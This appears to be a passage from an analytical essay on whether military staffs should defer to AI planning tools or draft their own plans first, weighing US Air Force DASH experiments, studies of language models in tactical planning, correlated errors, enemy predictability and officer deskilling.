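In July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets in DASH 2, part of the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

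Major General Robert Claude, who took part, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that not all of the machine's options were viable. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce COAs for problems such as moving aircraft to new bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), an Air Force release, reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their COAs met that standard. The release does not name the models or the judges, or explain the scoring. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel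 and available forces, so a viable plan may still be much worse than another one.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing COAs was also just one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit could execute.

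The 49-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how a model would compare with an experienced brigade staff that has hours to plan. The gap is still relevant because people and tools got the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, as a tired staff might in war.

The evidence from ground combat is less favourable to the model. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tuned a language model on military manuals using Palantir's AIP platform and tested it on battalion problems drafted by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent. It also handled graphics poorly, and a crossing plan depends heavily on map graphics.

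*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compared models with officers of various ranks on ten real battles. The researchers removed names, dates and places, and the models recognised none of the battles. The researchers judged the models' and officers' analyses partly by how well they matched what had happened. They concluded that models could offer valuable support but that command by AI alone was premature. Matching history is an imperfect test, because the winning side may have had a poor plan and good luck.

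The Army War College games of July 2025, in which GPT-4o overlooked limits on resources, support the same conclusion, but the plans were not scored. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that such models fail in new situations in war because they can only recombine patterns from past data. Their example is the exercise in which the model never mentioned Taiwan. But one omission by one model cannot establish a permanent limit, and the students missed Taiwan too, even though they can reason about new situations.

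All of these results date from 2025, and models have since become far better at long, detailed work. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read whole research papers and extract their statistics. A Claude model checked the figures from 30 of those papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. A model that can do this is much less likely to lose count of the bridging sets. But careful reading is only one part of planning, and the model could still misjudge what the enemy will do.

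Newer military tests have so far added little evidence about the quality of plans. The DASH series continued in 2026, but a September notice by Henley (2026) contains no scores for plans. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an item about an e-book by the company Scale AI, mentions a test in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups and produced work at least as good. The summary does not identify the testers or describe their method, so the evidence is weak.

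A contest with winners and losers would be more informative. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps scheduled online wargames between people and an AI opponent from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The AI, made by the company Strategy Robot, uses game-theory techniques to adapt to its opponent. The results should show who plays that game better, but not whether a staff with a language model should draft its own plan before consulting the model.

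### The case for deferring to the model

Suppose the model's plans are better on average. A staff that drafts its own plan and then defends it will sometimes send soldiers to the worse crossing site. The resulting deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a model's mistake, but they attract less attention. Investigators will find the model's plan if the brigade follows it and a battalion drowns, but if the brigade rejects the plan and loses 90 more soldiers than it had to, the losses will look normal for a river crossing.

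People are also bad at recognizing when they know better than the model. In the meal experiment, the AI alone identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, 18 points more often than people with a forcing step, who would have done better by copying it every time. Supporters of deference can therefore accept that the model makes mistakes and still argue that officers should overrule it only for a specific, checkable reason, such as a missing bridge.

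Speed and staff size are further reasons not to require a human draft first. A staff that spends an hour on its own draft gives the enemy another hour to dig in on the far bank. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues that AI agents could take over routine staff tasks and allow smaller, more resilient command posts. Smaller headquarters can move more easily and give off fewer radio signals, which makes them harder to find and attack. Keeping officers there only to produce a second draft might put more lives at risk than it saves. Richards and Arrington see the same advantage but warn that a small staff may not survive losing a section chief or a network link.

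Researchers have tested only part of this argument. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task, but the evidence comes from tasks with known answers. For plans, the central premise rests mainly on DASH 3, which did not test a staff in its normal working conditions. Nobody has counted how many more people would die if a headquarters were slower or larger.

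### The case for independent judgement

The most basic reply is that nobody knows p for a plan, because a brigade carries out only one and never learns how the others would have gone. An Air Force judge could score a COA as viable because it had enough fuel, without judging whether it was the best way to win. Without p, a commander can't tell which side of the break-even point the staff is on. The quality of the staff's own plans is just as uncertain, so not knowing p is a reason to challenge plans from both sources rather than evidence that officers plan better.

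Errors shared across units are a stronger objection, because they can matter even if the model is better on average. If ten brigades face the same problem and their human staffs independently choose a disastrous plan 10% of the time, one brigade fails on average, and the chance that five or more fail together is about 0.2%. If all ten instead follow one model that chooses a disastrous plan 3% of the time, the average falls to 0.3 brigades, but there is a 3% chance that all ten fail at once. An army might well prefer to lose single brigades more often than to run that risk.

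Experiments have found shared errors between copies of one model and between different models, but not in the plans of real brigades. The human staffs in the example are also more independent than real ones, since officers learn the same doctrine. There is better evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone because their errors partly cancelled out. That benefit requires human judgements that are not copies of the AI's.

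An enemy may also be able to predict the model. Suppose the enemy has a similar model, good maps and a fair idea of the brigade's orders. It can ask for the best crossing plan a hundred times and put its reserve where most of the answers point. With some invented chances of success, the brigade's choice looks like this:

| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade crosses north | 50% | 90% |
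| Brigade crosses south | 80% | 30% |

The northern crossing has the higher average success rate, but a brigade that always chooses it will meet a guarded bank and succeed 50% of the time. If the brigade chooses the north with a probability of 5/9 and the south otherwise, the enemy can't predict where it will cross, and it succeeds about 63% of the time wherever the enemy waits.

Predictability is a good argument against always taking the model's first choice, but only a weak one for having humans draft the plan. A commander could have the model prepare two plans and choose between them at random. Human staffs can be predictable too, especially if the enemy has read their manuals. A model with inconsistent output, such as the one Schroder and colleagues tested, would be harder to predict exactly. None of these public comparisons measured how well an enemy could predict the plans.

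Accuracy scores cannot settle the argument from responsibility. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good staff officers treat the problem as their own, since their advice affects both the commander's decision and soldiers' lives. An officer who merely passes on a plan may not understand it well enough to do that. Defenders of the model can answer that commanders have always been responsible for plans that others wrote, and that they are also responsible for rejecting a better plan. It is easier to test whether drafting a plan helps officers understand it. Researchers could give the same plan to two staffs, one that had drafted its own version first and one that had only read it, then simulate the loss of a key bridge halfway through the exercise and compare how well they adapt.

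Wilcox and Metcalf also expect officers who depend on AI to lose their ability to think critically. If they are right, a staff that defers to the model for several years will no longer notice its errors or be able to work without it when the network fails. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they pooled do not cover long-term effects on learning or skill, so those experiments can't confirm this. Even if the danger is real, a staff could keep up its skills by planning without the model in exercises, where rejecting good advice kills no one. The staff would then need to practise human-first planning regularly, but not to use it in every operation.

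### Routine missions

A brigade plans supply convoys far more often than river crossings and soon learns whether the trucks arrived, so it can estimate p for convoy plans. Suppose it follows the model's convoy plans 100 times and four contain a serious mistake. The model's error rate is then probably between 1% and 10%, well below the 21% at which forcing broke even for the ingredient choice.

The brigade should then let the model's plan stand unless someone finds a specific fault. An officer can still check a few facts, such as the load limit of each bridge on the route, because this takes minutes and seldom leads anyone to reject a good plan. The record must include outcomes such as late trucks and breakdowns as well as the errors officers noticed, because a careless staff will miss errors and make the model look better than it is. The brigade should also start a new record when the model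 or the enemy changes, because a model that planned safe convoys for a year may plan dangerous ones once the enemy begins to attack the road with drones.

### Novel missions

A first river crossing against a new enemy has no such record, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that officers should trust themselves more in new situations. DASH 3 used unfamiliar problems, and people did badly on them. *Confirmation bias* also cites a 2021 study in which people with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had trained on.

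It probably matters more whether the model receives the important facts. In DASH 3, the briefing contained them, and the best tool used them better than people did. At the river, an engineer may have walked the farm track the day before and seen the verge give way under a truck. The model cannot account for that unless somebody includes it in the input, and the engineer may not think to mention it until drafting a southern crossing. The commander may also know that the division would accept a late crossing but not the loss of its only bridging equipment, although nobody has written this down.

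Human-first drafting is therefore most useful for decisions that depend on local knowledge, the commander's priorities or the enemy's likely reaction. For the brigade, these include the crossing site, the feint and when to commit the first battalion. The model can work out fuel, march tables and loading plans from the start, and officers can check its totals. Richards and Arrington propose a similar division of labor for whole headquarters. AI would produce much of the information, and people would coordinate it and answer for it. They want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters first.

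Drafting first does not oblige the commander to choose the staff's plan. If the model's southern crossing has 90 fewer expected casualties than the staff's northern one, and the officers have checked the track, the smoke and the bridge and found no fault, pride in their draft is no reason to reject it. The commander might still choose the north because the enemy is likely to expect the south, but the staff should then say how many extra casualties it is accepting for surprise.
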